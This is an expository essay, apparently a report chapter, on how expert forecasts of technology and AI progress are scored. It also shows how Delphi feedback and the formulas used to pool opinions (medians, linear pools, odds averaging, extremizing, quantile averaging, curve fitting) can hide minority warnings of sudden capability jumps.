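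A good score is also easier to get in a fast-moving field, because almost anything a forecaster lists is likely to arrive within 30 years. Many things that nobody listed will arrive too, so forecasters could score 80% for computing and still miss the most important developments in it. Forecasters in the 2022 tournament underestimated AI and overestimated carbon capture and cheap hydrogen, which suggests that the difference between fields persists.

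### Too bold or too cautious

No review has a count of unlisted developments that happened. Several can detect a surprise in some narrower sense:

| Review | Forecasts scored | Rule | Result | Surprises it could count |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Albright | 100 innovations from 1967 | Average rating by eight judges | About 45% right | None |
| Ono and Wedemeyer | 24 trends and 17 events from 1975 | Comparison with 25 experts' view of 1991 | Trends correlated; about half of events right | None outside the list |
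| Parenté and Anderson-Parenté | 18 scenarios from 1981 | Whether each prediction proved right | 72% right | Any of nine rejected scenarios that happened |
| Yokoo | Topics from Japan's first five surveys | Expert panels; partial success counts | About 70% realised | None; early arrivals count as hits |
| Mullins | 435 forecasts from 1964–2000 | Arrival within 30% of the forecast's length | About 35% right | Early arrivals of listed events |
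| Kott and Perconti | 81 forecasts from the 1990s | Army scientists' judgement, with partial credit | 76% | A few technologies that a source had ruled out |

The percentages in this table are not comparable because they rest on different sets of forecasts and different scoring rules. Gordon himself judged that 68% of the 1964 science forecasts due by 2000 were on target. Mullins's 16% comes from a wider set of items in the same study and a much stricter rule. Kott and Perconti offer 89% as an alternative score, which counts every forecast that pointed to a promising direction of active research and so would accept a forecast of fusion power by 1986.

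Forecasters who grade their own work can be even more generous. In *How Accurate Are Your Forecasts?*, Hines reviewed 107 forecasts for 2025 that he and his colleagues had made in the 1990s. One was that energy use per person in advanced countries would fall to 66% of its 1990 level. Hines rated it "on track" in 2009, though he noted that on present trends it would not happen by 2025. He put his team's accuracy at about 67%, and later wrote that rereading the work of Albright's outside panel was like a splash of cold water.

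Most of the errors that reviewers can count are over-optimistic forecasts. Kahn and Wiener expected at least 83 successes and got about 45. In *Should we trust the oracle?*, Kreling went back to the contributors to a 1969 Delphi study and found that their forecasts had been over-optimistic and that many of the contributors were thoroughly disillusioned with the project. But lists of expected events are bound to lean this way, because they include the forecasts that were too bold and leave out most of the developments that forecasters were too cautious to predict.

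The US Air Force reached the opposite verdict on one of its own studies. Project Forecast (1963–64) surveyed the technologies that looked most promising for future aircraft and weapons. *Shortcuts to the Future* (Air & Space Forces Magazine, 1987) quotes Major David Glasgow, an officer on the successor study, who said that a later re-examination had found it "extremely conservative" virtually across the board. Much more had happened than it predicted. Project Forecast also did not recommend heavy investment in computers and software, because the Air Force expected industry to develop what it needed. Industry did so for mainframes but designed microprocessor chips mainly for commercial buyers.

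This is useful evidence that experts can be too cautious, particularly about computing, but it is weaker than the scored reviews. The magazine does not count hits and misses, so all four cells of the table are empty. The Air Force also funded the technologies the study recommended, which helped them arrive. And Glasgow had a successor study to promote, Forecast II, which he expected to prove too conservative as well. The magazine thought Forecast II's flagship, an aerospace plane that would take off from a runway and fly into orbit, would probably be ready for demonstration before 2000. The government cancelled the plane in the early 1990s, before anyone had built one.

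## Experiments on whether group feedback silences minority views

Reviewers score Delphi panels on their final answers, which experts give after seeing a summary of one another's views at least once. By then, someone who first expected a sudden advance may have moved towards the majority. If this happens often, correct warnings disappear before anyone outside the panel can read them. Experiments since the 1960s partly support this concern.

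### How a dissenter can disappear

Many later Delphi studies have kept some form of the sequence Gordon and Helmer used in 1964. In the third of their four questionnaires, they told the panel roughly when most members expected each event. Only members whose dates fell outside that span had to explain briefly why. The organisers condensed the objections into a sentence or two, printed them beside the majority's date in the fourth questionnaire, and asked everyone to answer again.

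At several stages, an elicitation can hide the forecast of an expert who expects a jump. Medians and quartiles depend on the order of the answers, not on how extreme they are, so an answer of three years has the same effect on the summary as an answer of twelve if both fall below the lower quartile. On a panel of 14 or 15, the usual size in 1964, three or four people fall below that quartile, and their colleagues cannot tell from the summary how early their forecasts are.

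Asking for reasons gives people who disagree extra work, which they can avoid by moving their answers inside the span. If they do give reasons, the organisers reword them before passing them to the other members. Where the organisers already saw reasonable agreement, they did not ask for a new date. For example, they announced that reliable weather forecasts were between 5 and 35 years away and asked members to object if they disagreed.

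Suppose nine experts expect a breakthrough in 5, 8, 20, 25, 30, 35, 40, 50 and 60 years. The median is 30 years, and the quartile range runs from 20 to 40. After seeing those figures, each expert moves halfway towards the median. The median is still 30, but the quartile range now runs from 25 to 35, so the panel looks twice as precise. The lowest forecast has risen from 5 years to 17.5. If the breakthrough comes after 8 years, one first-round forecast was exactly right, but the closest second-round forecast is off by 9.5 years.

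### Agreement in the 1964 study

Gordon and Helmer compared the first and last quartile ranges for every repeated question on four of their panels. The typical final range was about five eighths as wide as the first. The science panel's ranges shrank most, to 60% of their original width, and the automation panel's least, to 73%.

These figures probably overstate how readily experts agree, because the organisers had dropped some questions on which the first answers differed widely. Some disagreements also remained after every round. The science panel's final range for linking a human brain directly to a computer still ran from 1990 to "never".

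The most interesting AI forecast began as a suggestion that computers would become the most significant intelligence on Earth. The organisers replaced this with an event that was easier to check, a machine that could comprehend standard IQ tests and score above 150. In the third questionnaire, the automation panel's median date was 1995, with a quartile range of 1985 to 2025. In the next round, the median fell to 1990 and the range narrowed to 1984 to 2000.

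The range had shrunk from 40 years to 16. That is narrow even for this study, in which the quartile range was on average about as long as the predicted wait for the event. At that ratio, a median of 1990 would have had a range from about 1981 to 2007.

The panel had tightened its agreement around a date that proved decades too early. The item required a machine that could answer questions printed in English. In 2012 researchers at the University of Gothenburg announced a program that scored 150, but only on number sequences and picture puzzles. The earliest plausible date is 2023, when the psychologist Eka Roivainen gave ChatGPT most of the verbal part of a standard adult test and put its verbal IQ at 155. That is 33 years after the panel's median, and a strict judge would choose a later year because the item also allowed for questions with diagrams.

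The third-round range had included 2023, but the final range missed it by 23 years. At least a quarter of the panel had put the even-chance date at 2025 or later, so the final range left out a more accurate minority view. However, this minority was the cautious one. The fourth questionnaire included an opposing argument that such a machine would arrive within 20 years because researchers would have solved general pattern recognition by then. The median then moved earlier, toward the view of those who wrongly expected rapid progress.

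Feedback may not be the only cause. The wording and the panel's membership had also changed, as they had for the item on personality drugs. The organisers had added a note to the final question saying that "comprehend" meant only the ability to respond to the questions, which makes the feat sound easier. News can also change opinions. On the panel about preventing war, nobody who answered both the first and the last questionnaire raised their estimate of the chance of a major war within ten years. Gordon and Helmer thought that events in the seven months between the two had made most of them more hopeful. Experimenters needed control groups and questions with known answers to separate the effects of feedback from those of other influences.

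### Dalkey's experiments with known answers

In 1968, Dalkey announced that a group becomes more accurate as it goes through the rounds. His fuller report, *The Delphi Method* (Dalkey, 1969), gives the numbers, which show a smaller improvement than the announcement suggested.

The participants were students, mostly from the University of California, Los Angeles, in groups of 11 to 30. They answered factual questions with known answers, such as how many telephones were in use in Africa in 1965. They did not know the answers but knew enough to make an informed guess. Between rounds, Dalkey's team showed them the median and quartiles of their group's answers and asked them to answer again.

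First answers to the same question often differed by a factor of 10,000, so Dalkey measured errors as ratios. He divided the group's median by the true answer and took the absolute value of the natural logarithm. If the true answer is 1,000, medians of 500 and 2,000 both give an error of 0.69.

After one round of feedback, the median was more accurate on 89 questions, less accurate on 51 and unchanged on 80, so about 64% of the medians that moved became more accurate. None of the eleven groups had more answers get worse than get better. The effect is real, but Dalkey himself called the improvement "not particularly impressive".

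He also checked whether people improve simply by thinking again. Three groups answered 20 questions twice, and only one of them saw the group's figures in between:

| Before the second answer | Medians that improved | Unchanged | Medians that got worse |
|---|---|---|---|
| A day's wait, with feedback | 8 | 7 | 5 |
| A day's wait, no feedback | 9 | 2 | 9 |
| Half an hour's wait, no feedback | 4 | 9 | 7 |

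Thinking again without feedback did not help, and feedback may have helped a little. Both groups that had gone without feedback then received it before answering a third time. The half-hour group improved on nine questions and got worse on five, while the other group improved on six and got worse on six. Dalkey described this as definite improvement, which overstates the results.

He explains the overall gain by looking at who changed their answers. The further people were from the median, the more likely they were to change, at least up to about twice the quartile's distance from the median. People who kept their first answer tended to be near the median and more accurate. When the others moved towards the middle, they therefore brought the group's average closer to the answers of these more accurate members.

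Group feedback improves a forecast only if the people who know most are already near the median. An expert who foresees a jump that colleagues do not expect is far from the median, and so is among the most likely to revise toward it. If that expert is right, feedback makes the group's forecast less accurate.

### Did accuracy grow as much as agreement?

In the first round, Dalkey found that a group's average error rose in proportion to the spread of its answers, so close agreement was a fair sign that the group was near the truth. Feedback brought the answers much closer together, but the errors did not shrink to match, so for a given spread the average error was larger in the second round than in the first. He concluded that "too much convergence has occurred".

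Dalkey compared the process to two forces, one pulling people towards the median and a much weaker one pulling them towards the truth. When a group's first answer was very accurate, further changes tended to make it worse. He hoped to weaken the median's influence by telling people where they stood in the group, such as in the top tenth, without giving them a number to aim for.

If experts in a Delphi study give forecasts within a ten-year range before seeing one another's answers, that is evidence that they reached similar conclusions independently. The same range after three rounds of feedback is weaker evidence, because some experts may have moved towards the others. If a study publishes only its final round, readers cannot tell how much of the agreement was there at the start.

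Defenders of Delphi rely heavily on the exchange of reasons, which should give a well-informed dissenter the chance to persuade the rest. Dalkey also tested the effect of this exchange. In one group, people whose second answers lay outside the first round's quartile range wrote down their reasons, and the organisers summarised these for the whole group before everyone answered a third time. A control group went through the same rounds without seeing reasons. Seeing the reasons did not make the answers more accurate.

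This result is discouraging, but it comes from a single small experiment in which the students could offer one another little except guesses. Dalkey pointed out that he had not tried feeding back hard information, which might work better than what he called "piling opinion on opinion". An AI researcher with an unpublished result would have more to offer a group than these students did.

Organisers also cannot easily tell which dissenters to take seriously. In several experiments, Dalkey asked people to rate their own competence or confidence, hoping to find a subgroup that was more accurate than the whole group, but he never found one. The average self-rating for a question did indicate how accurate the group's answer was, though not which member to believe.

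### Sackman's attack and the replies

The harshest criticism also came from RAND. In *Delphi Assessment*, Sackman (1974) argued that organisers who show people the median are in effect telling them the correct answer. He called the resulting agreement "specious consensus" and recommended that governments and companies drop the standard method until somebody had validated it.

Sackman drew on the psychologist Muzafer Sherif's experiments of the 1930s. Sherif put people in a completely dark room with one fixed point of light, which appears to drift because the eye has nothing to compare it with. When people judged alone how far it moved, their estimates differed widely. Once they heard one another's answers, their estimates converged within a few sessions, even though the light had not moved. Delphi panels also converge within three or four rounds, and Sackman thought the cause was the same.

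He took another example from a 1938 study by Douglas McGregor, who asked 246 people to predict the size of the US Communist Party for the following year. With no information, the middle half of their answers ran from 100,000 to 1,000,000. McGregor then gave them membership figures that were five times too large, and the middle half narrowed to between 160,000 and 180,000, although the actual membership was about 35,000.

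Both examples show that people can agree without learning anything true, but neither is quite a Delphi study. McGregor's subjects believed they had been given official statistics, which most people would sensibly trust more than strangers' guesses. There was no movement to estimate in Sherif's dark room, so the group could not get closer to the truth. Dalkey's questions had true answers, and the groups' medians moved towards them more often than away.

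Sackman's one example of a wrong forecast after feedback was a Delphi study of the 1952 US presidential election. Over four rounds, its seven panelists converged on a win for Adlai Stevenson, who lost to Dwight Eisenhower by a wide margin. A single election with seven forecasters is weak evidence about the method.

His practical complaints are stronger. He objected that graphs of the quartile range leave out half the panel, including everyone with an extreme view. He suspected that the last few dissenters give in partly to spare everyone another tedious round, although he had not measured this. He also timed himself as a panelist in a Delphi study for Bell Canada and averaged 19 seconds per question. A panelist who has spent so little time on an answer has little reason to defend it when the median differs.

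Gordon and Helmer had already replied to a version of this criticism in their 1964 paper. They accepted that their emphasis on the median and quartiles might have been unfair to the "far-out predictor", who could turn out to be right. But they thought this was a fault in how they had run the study. In a proper Delphi, they argued, the panel rejects an extreme opinion only after its holder has failed to justify it. They also described feedback as mild, anonymous social pressure, and thought it better than exposing experts to a persuasive speaker or a famous colleague in a meeting.

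Peter Goldschmidt replied to Sackman in 1975, agreeing that many Delphi studies were poor but accusing him of confusing bad applications with the method. Joseph Coates argued in the same year that Sackman had missed the point, because people use Delphi to get considered judgement on problems that nobody can yet study scientifically.

Coates's defence works for a study meant to stimulate discussion, but not for one whose median date a government reads as a forecast. Goldschmidt's defence is harder to dismiss, since nothing obliges organisers to hide the extreme answers or rush the panel. Still, Gordon and Helmer's safeguard depends on panellists changing their minds in response to reasons, and in Dalkey's experiment the reasons had not improved the answers.

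### Later evidence on majorities and reasons

Two later reviews seem to contradict each other. Fred Woudenberg's *An Evaluation of Delphi* (1991) found no evidence that Delphi is more accurate than other ways of collecting judgements. He concluded that panels reach agreement mainly because the statistical feedback pressures people to conform, not because they share information.

Gene Rowe and George Wright, in *The Delphi Technique as a Forecasting Tool* (1999), counted the experiments that compared Delphi with other methods. Delphi groups did better than simply pooling separate answers in 12 studies and worse in two. They did better than ordinary discussion groups in five studies and worse in one. The other comparisons were ties. This count does not show how large the advantage was, and many of the experiments used students and much simplified feedback.

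The reviews disagree about accuracy, but Woudenberg could be right about the pressure to conform even if Rowe and Wright are right about the results. On most questions the majority is nearer the truth than a randomly chosen dissenter, so a group can improve its average score by yielding to the majority, but it will do worst on the questions where the minority knows better.

Rowe and Wright later studied this directly with Andrew McColl. In *Judgment Change during Delphi-like Procedures* (2005), they reported that majorities drew minorities strongly towards their view, even when the majority was wrong. The participants never met, so anonymity had not removed the pull. Anonymity can spare people the embarrassment of standing alone, but they may still think that so many others are unlikely to be wrong.

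In a Swiss experiment, Jan Lorenz and colleagues asked 144 students factual questions and let some of them see other people's estimates before answering again (*How Social Influence Can Undermine the Wisdom of Crowd Effect*, 2011). Here too, seeing the estimates made the answers more alike, but it did not reduce the group's collective error, and the students became more confident.

The evidence on sharing reasons is a little more encouraging than Dalkey's. In a 1996 experiment on short-term forecasts, Rowe and Wright gave some people only the group's figures and others the reasons behind the forecasts. Those who saw reasons changed their forecasts less readily, but the changes they made tended to be improvements. If that holds for experts, circulating arguments instead of medians would protect minority views, because fewer dissenters would give way to a bare number and a good argument would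 be more likely to persuade others.

### What almanac questions leave out

Dalkey's students guessed the number of telephones in Africa, a figure that was already known. Experts forecasting a technological breakthrough have no known answer to check against, since it may come next year, in a century or never. This difference between the two kinds of question matters most in the tails, the extreme parts of the range of possible outcomes, where a jump would be.

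When Dalkey plotted the students' first answers on a logarithmic scale, they formed roughly a bell curve. The median is a sensible summary of such answers. Experts on a possible breakthrough may instead split into a group who think it is close and a group who think it is very distant. The median then falls within the larger group, and feedback encourages the smaller group to move towards it.

The scoring also gives every question the same weight. About 36% of the medians that moved in Dalkey's experiments moved the wrong way, and a government would give more weight to one of those failures if it meant losing a warning about a dangerous technology. A method can do well in this kind of experiment by improving most answers slightly, even if it fails on the few that matter most.

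Dalkey claimed some support from real forecasting. He said exercises in predicting economic, technological and other events had produced similar patterns of disagreement and convergence, though he wanted better-controlled tests. He also cited a 1966 dissertation by Robert Campbell, in which graduate students forecast 16 economic indicators. The Delphi groups were more accurate on 13, and groups that chose their own methods were more accurate on two.

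Sackman objected that Campbell's comparison groups had no leaders and had to work to a rigid timetable. He also noted that Campbell had not checked whether extending past figures would have done as well. The second objection matters more here, because forecasts of next quarter's economic figures test whether a group can continue a trend. A group could do that very well while suppressing every member who expected the trend to break.

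In a closer test, researchers would give one or two members decisive evidence that the others lacked, then check whether those members' answer was still present in the final round. Dalkey's students had only their own general knowledge and the group's answers and opinions, which he gave them.

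## How the arithmetic of combining opinions treats extreme views

Even if every dissenter keeps their view through every round, the organisers of an elicitation still have to combine the panel's answers into one number, which they do with a formula. When a minority expects a jump, the choice of formula can change the published probability by a factor of more than 200.

### Ten experts, five answers

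Suppose ten experts estimate the chance of a particular jump in AI capability within three years. Two say 60% and eight say 2%.

The simplest summary is the median, which is the middle answer after sorting, or the average of the middle two if the panel has an even number of experts. A trimmed mean drops equal numbers of answers from the top and bottom and averages the rest. The linear pool is a weighted average of all the probabilities, Σ wᵢpᵢ, where the weights wᵢ sum to 1. Here each expert has a weight of one tenth.

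Other formulas work with odds. A probability p corresponds to odds of p/(1 − p), so 60% becomes 1.5 and 2% becomes 1/49. The geometric mean of odds is the nth root of the product of the n experts' odds, which here is 1.5^0.2 × (1/49)^0.8, or 0.048. Odds of o correspond to a probability of o/(1 + o), in this case 4.6%. Extremizing raises the aggregate odds to a power greater than 1. With a power of 2.5, odds of 0.048 become 0.0005.

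| Formula | Two experts at 60%, eight at 2% | Same panel, but one of the eight says 0.0001% |
|---|---|---|
| Median | 2% | 2% |
| Mean without the highest and lowest answer | 9.25% | 9.25% |
| Linear pool | 13.6% | 13.4% |
| Geometric mean of odds | 4.6% | 1.8% |
| Geometric mean of odds, extremized by 2.5 | 0.05% | 0.004% |

The median would still be 2% if four of the ten experts said 60%. With five it would be 31%, and with six it would be 60%. In a repeated panel, the number of experts who say 60% could therefore rise from zero to four without changing the published median. The linear pool rises by 5.8 percentage points each time an expert switches from 2% to 60%. The trimmed mean depends on how much the organisers trim. With two dissenters, dropping two answers from each end would remove both and bring the result down to 2%.

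In the last column of the table, one expert's near-certainty that nothing will happen cuts the geometric mean of the odds by more than half. An answer of exactly 0% would reduce it to zero, whatever the other nine said. *Algorithmic Bayesian Epistemology* (2024), a thesis by Eric Neyman, counts this sensitivity as an advantage, because an expert who gives a very low probability may know something. On a panel about AI jumps, though, one overconfident sceptic can outweigh several people who see a real possibility.

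### Pooled evidence or rival models

The right formula depends on why the experts disagree. They may have different information. *Combining Information from Multiple Forecasters* gives the example of two political analysts, one living in Russia and the other in the United States, who each follow the local news. Experts may also interpret the same information differently.

Gneiting and Ranjan (2011) write in *Combining Predictive Distributions* that in the first case, an organiser would ideally combine the experts' information and make one forecast from all of it. They accept that this is rarely possible and quote an earlier paper that lists company confidentiality among the obstacles.

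Suppose all ten experts began at 2%, and eight have learned nothing since. The other two have each seen an unpublished result that raised their estimate to 60%. To move the odds from 1/49 to 1.5, each result must be 73.5 times as likely if the jump is coming as if it isn't. If the results came from unrelated projects, somebody who knew both would multiply the starting odds by 73.5 twice, getting odds of 110 to 1, or a probability of 99%. If both experts saw the same result, the correct answer is 60%. All five formulas give far less than either figure, and each gives the same answer in both situations because the ten estimates are identical.

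Extremizing is an attempt to recover some of this lost evidence. Neyman and Roughgarden (2021), in *Are You Smarter Than a Random Expert?*, explain it with a coin of unknown bias, where every bias is equally likely. Two experts each see one flip. An expert who sees heads should put the chance of heads on another flip at 2/3. If both see heads, the average of their estimates is still 2/3, but someone who had seen both flips should say 3/4.

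In this example the correction pushes the average away from the prior, the probability that everyone would have given before seeing any evidence. For the coin that is 50%, so pushing away from the prior and pushing away from 50% come to the same thing. For a jump they can be opposites. To extremize away from a prior with odds o₀, one replaces the aggregate odds o with o₀ × (o/o₀)^a, where a is the extremizing factor. With a = 2.5, the panel's 4.6% becomes:

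- 0.05% from a prior of 50%, as in the table
- 1.4% from a prior of 10%
- 15% from a prior of 2%
- 33% from a prior of 1%

If jumps of this kind are rare, an average forecast of 4.6% is a sign that some experts have seen evidence for one, and the usual extremizing lowers the figure when it should raise it. *Bayesian Ensembles of Binary-Event Forecasts* (2017) also concludes that any aggregation method should account for the prior.

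*Combining Probability Forecasts and Understanding Probability Extremizing through Information Diversity* (2015) reports that extremizing has generally improved averages of real forecasts, but that teams of superforecasters often need little or none. *Combining and Extremizing Real-Valued Forecasts* (2015) explains the difference by how much information the forecasters share, with close collaborators needing little extremizing and people with widely different sources needing a lot. A Delphi panel whose members have spent three rounds reading one another's arguments is more like a group of close collaborators. If some members moved only because the majority disagreed with them, extremizing would make the panel's combined forecast overconfident.

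The linear pool makes more sense when experts have rival models of the world. Suppose two of the ten think a single new training method could produce the jump, while the other eight think progress depends on steady growth in computing power. If an outsider thinks each expert is equally likely to have the right model, the chance of a jump is 0.2 × 60% + 0.8 × 2%, which is the linear pool's 13.6%. *Average probabilities, not log odds* argues for the same rule with two experts who say 1% and 10%. Someone who doesn't know which of them to trust should say 5.5%, whereas the geometric mean of odds gives 3.2%.

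People often disagree about AI because they interpret much the same public events differently. Murphy and colleagues, for example, quote two members of their LEAP panel on how fast AI will progress by 2030. One wrote that nothing in the two and a half years since ChatGPT's release would justify expecting rapid progress. The other called the last three years' progress "qualitatively immense" and thought the next five could lead to highly autonomous systems. Employees of AI companies also have private evidence, so disagreement within a panel can come from differences in both interpretation and evidence, but the linear pool is probably the better default for questions about jumps.

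### Calibrated experts, uncalibrated average

The linear pool, which averages the experts' forecasts, is too uncertain when each expert is calibrated and they do not always agree. Gneiting and Ranjan prove this for forecasts of any numerical quantity.

An outcome's score is its percentile in an expert's forecast, written as a fraction, so an outcome at the 90th percentile scores 0.9. A calibrated expert's scores spread evenly between 0 and 1, with a variance of 1/12. The linear pool averages the experts' forecasts, so its score for an outcome is the average of their scores. When the experts are calibrated, averaging brings extreme scores closer to the middle unless the experts' scores always match, so the variance of the pool's scores falls below 1/12. Outcomes then land in the pool's tails less often than they should.

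The linear pool would exaggerate the danger of jumps if experts were calibrated, but most are overconfident. Few of those in Cooke's 49 studies passed the 5% calibration test. When Cooke (2022), in *Averaging quantiles, variance shrinkage, and overconfidence*, averaged their probabilities with equal weights, the result failed the same test in only two of the studies. The experts' ranges were too narrow and pooling widened them, so the two errors largely cancelled out.

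Gneiting and Ranjan also prove that reweighting the experts cannot always correct the pool. If every expert's range is too wide, for example, a weighted average of those ranges will be too wide as well. They recommend passing the pooled probability through an adjustable curve, which can widen or narrow the forecast. *Forecast combinations* (2022), a review of fifty years of research, reports that a more flexible version of this correction substantially outperformed the plain linear pool.

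An analyst needs a record of past forecasts and outcomes to set the curve. Gneiting and Ranjan tested theirs on stock-market returns and daily maximum temperatures at Seattle-Tacoma Airport, which provide new outcomes at least every working day, but nobody has a comparable record for AI jumps.

### Two experts and one date

Many elicitations ask for a range of dates, which gives the organisers another choice to make. Suppose one expert's forecast for a breakthrough is a normal (bell-shaped) curve centred on 2030, with a standard deviation of 2 years. Another expert's curve is centred on 2060, with a standard deviation of 10 years.

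An organiser can average their probabilities for each date. The first expert gives a 93.3% chance that the breakthrough comes before 2033 and the second gives 0.3%, so the average is about 47%. This is the linear pool again, and its curve has two humps.

The organiser can instead average the experts' dates at each probability, a method called quantile averaging. A quantile is the date by which an expert's cumulative probability reaches a given level. The first expert reaches 2.3% in 2026 and the second in 2040. Those dates average to 2033, so the combined forecast gives only about a 2% chance of a breakthrough before then. *Flexible Model Aggregation for Quantile Regression* (2021) shows that averaging the quantiles of two normal curves always produces another normal curve, whose centre and standard deviation are the averages of the original two.

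| | Mean date | Median date | Standard deviation | Chance before 2033 | Chance in 2040–2050 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| First expert | 2030 | 2030 | 2 years | 93% | Almost 0% |
| Second expert | 2060 | 2060 | 10 years | 0.3% | 14% |
| Averaged probabilities | 2045 | 2035 | 16.6 years | 47% | 7% |
| Averaged quantiles | 2045 | 2045 | 6 years | 2% | 60% |

The quantile average puts 60% of its probability on the 2040s, a decade that the first expert has practically ruled out and the second thinks unlikely. A government that relied on it would see a moderately confident forecast of 2045 and no sign that one of its two advisers expected the breakthrough within a few years. The linear pool does show that early forecast, but only to people who look at the whole curve. Its median, 2035, falls between the two humps, in a period to which neither expert gives much probability.

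Geometrically averaging the experts' odds that the breakthrough comes before 2033 gives 18%. Averaging their complete curves the same way gives a narrow curve centred on 2031 and a 75% chance of a breakthrough before 2033, because the more confident expert dominates the result. The linear pool gives 47% in both cases.

Statisticians disagree about whether to average probabilities or quantiles. Lichtendahl, Grushka-Cockayne and Winkler (2013), in *Is it better to average probabilities or quantiles?*, prove that the two averages always have the same mean and that the quantile average has the lower variance. They consider the lower variance a possible advantage, and support this with forecasts of economic growth and inflation from the Survey of Professional Forecasters.

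Cooke reaches the opposite conclusion from his 49 studies. The quantile average failed a calibration test at the 5% level in 28 of them, and at the 0.1% level in 15. He attributes this to its variance, which does not depend on how far apart the experts' forecasts are. If the second expert expected the breakthrough in 2160 instead of 2060, the quantile average would be centered on 2095 but still have a standard deviation of 6 years. The linear pool would still give a 47% chance of the breakthrough before 2033.

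The two findings may be compatible. Economists who forecast next year's growth all see the same official statistics, so their curves probably overlap a lot, and averaging quantiles then does little harm. Cooke's studies include panels whose ranges barely overlap. He does recommend quantile averaging for interpolation, such as estimating how widely a pollutant will spread 15 km downwind from forecasts for 10 and 20 km, where the answer should lie in the middle. The method is less suited to combining two rival theories about when a breakthrough will come, because neither theory implies a date halfway between them.

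*Angular Combining of Forecasts of Probability Distributions* (2023) proposes a compromise between the two averages. This compromise may well improve routine forecasts, but it would still move some of the two experts' probability into years that both consider unlikely.

### Disagreement between experts and doubt within each

The linear pool's variance is the average of the experts' own variances plus the variance of their means. The first part measures the experts' doubt and the second measures their disagreement. For the two experts on dates, the first part is (4 + 100)/2 = 52 and the second is 15² = 225, so disagreement accounts for 81% of the total. The quantile average has a variance of 36, which is less than the first part alone.

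The same sum works for yes-or-no questions, where the variance of a probability p is p(1 − p). On the panel of ten, the experts' own doubt contributes 0.064 to the variance and their disagreement contributes 0.054, or 46% of the total. If all ten experts had said 13.6%, the linear pool would be the same, but disagreement would account for none of the variance. Publishing this share beside the pool would therefore show readers how divided the experts were.

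Murphy and colleagues also publish this split for individual LEAP questions. For the share of US work hours that generative AI will assist, the standard deviation of the pooled forecast grows from 5.7 percentage points for 2025 to 22 for 2030, and the part due to disagreement rises from 35% to 47%. The experts are less sure about the later year, and they also disagree more.

LEAP's results also show how much spread the usual summary leaves out. The median expert's 25th and 75th percentiles for 2030 were 9% and 28% of work hours, but the middle half of the pooled forecast ran from 7.3% to 34.6%. Murphy and colleagues warn readers not to treat the narrower range as an ordinary confidence interval.

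A large share of disagreement can mean either two opposed camps or an even spread of opinion, since both can have the same variance. For instance, quartiles show that the panel disagreed about whether AI would solve a Millennium Prize problem, but only a chart of all the answers would show whether the experts had split into camps.

### How curve fitting removes a second hump

The linear pool can keep a second hump only if the experts' individual curves still contain it. In AI surveys they often don't, because organisers usually ask each expert for three points and fill in the rest of the curve themselves.

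LEAP asks experts for their 25th, 50th and 75th percentiles. Its analysts fit a smooth curve to each expert's three answers, then combine the curves in a linear pool. They use a beta curve for a quantity with both a lower and an upper limit, such as a test score, and a gamma curve for a quantity with only one limit. *Forecasting Transformative AI* (Gruetzemacher, Paradice and Lee, 2019) surveyed people at three AI conferences, asking how many years it would take for various kinds of AI to have a 10%, 50% and 90% chance of existing. It also fitted a gamma curve to each person's answers, following an earlier survey by Katja Grace and colleagues.

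A gamma curve never has more than one hump. A beta curve can rise towards both ends of its range, but it cannot have two humps in between, or one in the middle and another near the top.

Suppose an expert is forecasting the best AI score on a difficult test in 2030. The expert thinks there is an 85% chance that ordinary progress leaves the score below 60%, and a 15% chance that a new method takes it above 90%. The expert's 25th, 50th and 75th percentiles are 20%, 30% and 40%. A beta distribution fits those three numbers well, but it puts the chance of a score above 90% at less than 1 in 10,000.

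The expert thought a jump was possible, but the organisers' curve fitting removed that possibility before any averaging. If all ten members of a panel held this view, each would give a 15% chance of a score above 90% when asked directly, but the linear pool of their fitted curves would put that chance below one in 10,000.

Murphy and colleagues acknowledge that their method has to extrapolate below the 25th percentile and above the 75th, and that the results "might be less reliable in the tails". Those two regions contain half of each expert's probability. Gruetzemacher, Paradice and Lee asked for the 10th and 90th percentiles, which leaves only a fifth unmeasured. Doing the same here would not preserve the 15% in this example unless the analysts also stopped using a single-humped curve.

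Curve fitting does not always make sudden advances look less likely. Suppose an expert thinks that one of two research programmes will succeed and gives each an even chance. The first would take about 6 years, with a standard deviation of 2, and the second about 28 years, with a standard deviation of 3.5. The quartiles are then 6, 14 and 28 years. A gamma curve passes almost exactly through all three, and it slopes downwards more or less from the start:

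| Period | Expert's own probability | Fitted gamma curve |
|---|---|---|
| Within 3 years | 3% | 14% |
| 4 to 8 years from now | 34% | 15% |
| 10 to 20 years from now | 2% | 24% |

The fitted curve overstates the expert's probability of an advance in the next three years and halves it for the years when the expert thinks the first programme would succeed. The quartiles match in both columns, so checking the fit against the survey answers would not reveal these errors.

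### The case for the median

One good reason to publish medians is that they resist careless answers. Suppose all ten experts think a jump has a 2% chance, but one misreads the question and enters 98%. The median stays at 2%, while the linear pool rises to 11.6%, not far from the 13.6% that came from two real dissenters.

The median's resistance to extreme answers matters most for dates, because respondents can name a date as distant as they like. Gruetzemacher, Paradice and Lee asked when AI systems with broad abilities would be able to do 99% of the tasks people are paid for. For a 50% chance of this happening, the median answer was 50 years and the mean was 106. Among 150 respondents, a single answer of 4,000 years raises the mean by about 27 years, so the median is the better summary.

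The median's protection against extreme answers is much less necessary for probabilities, because they have an upper limit. One member of a panel of n people can change an equally weighted linear pool by at most 1/n. That is 10 percentage points on a panel of ten, which is a real problem, but only 0.3 points on a panel of 339 experts, the size of LEAP's. The organisers of a small panel can ask someone who entered 98% whether they meant it, whereas the median discards considered warnings and mistakes alike.

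When a question has several possible outcomes, the median probabilities may not add up to 100%. If three experts give slow, moderate and rapid progress probabilities of 60/30/10, 10/60/30 and 30/10/60, the median for each outcome is 30%, and the medians add up to only 90%. Murphy and colleagues switched from medians to averages for LEAP's scenario questions to avoid this.

The other defence is that medians usually improve accuracy, as they have in scored forecasts of AI test results. They can do so and still fail systematically on jumps. Forecasters often use the Brier score, which is the squared difference between the stated probability and the outcome (1 if the event happens, 0 if it doesn't), so lower is better. Suppose a panel often splits as the ten experts did, and the event happens in 7% of those cases. The median of 2% then has an average Brier score of 0.068, and the linear pool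 of 13.6% has 0.069. The median scores slightly better even though the events happen three and a half times as often as it implies.

The median beats the linear pool on this score whenever such events happen in fewer than 7.8% of cases. An organiser who chose a formula by its past score could therefore keep one that consistently understated the danger.

For a government, the cost of a mistake may matter more than the score. Suppose preparing for the jump costs $1 million and would save $20 million if the jump came. Preparing is worthwhile if the chance of a jump is above 5%. A government using the median (2%) or the geometric mean of odds (4.6%) would therefore do nothing, while one using the trimmed mean (9.25%) or the linear pool (13.6%) would prepare. Before deciding, officials who saw all ten answers could ask the two dissenters what they knew.

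## How often technologies, and AI, have jumped

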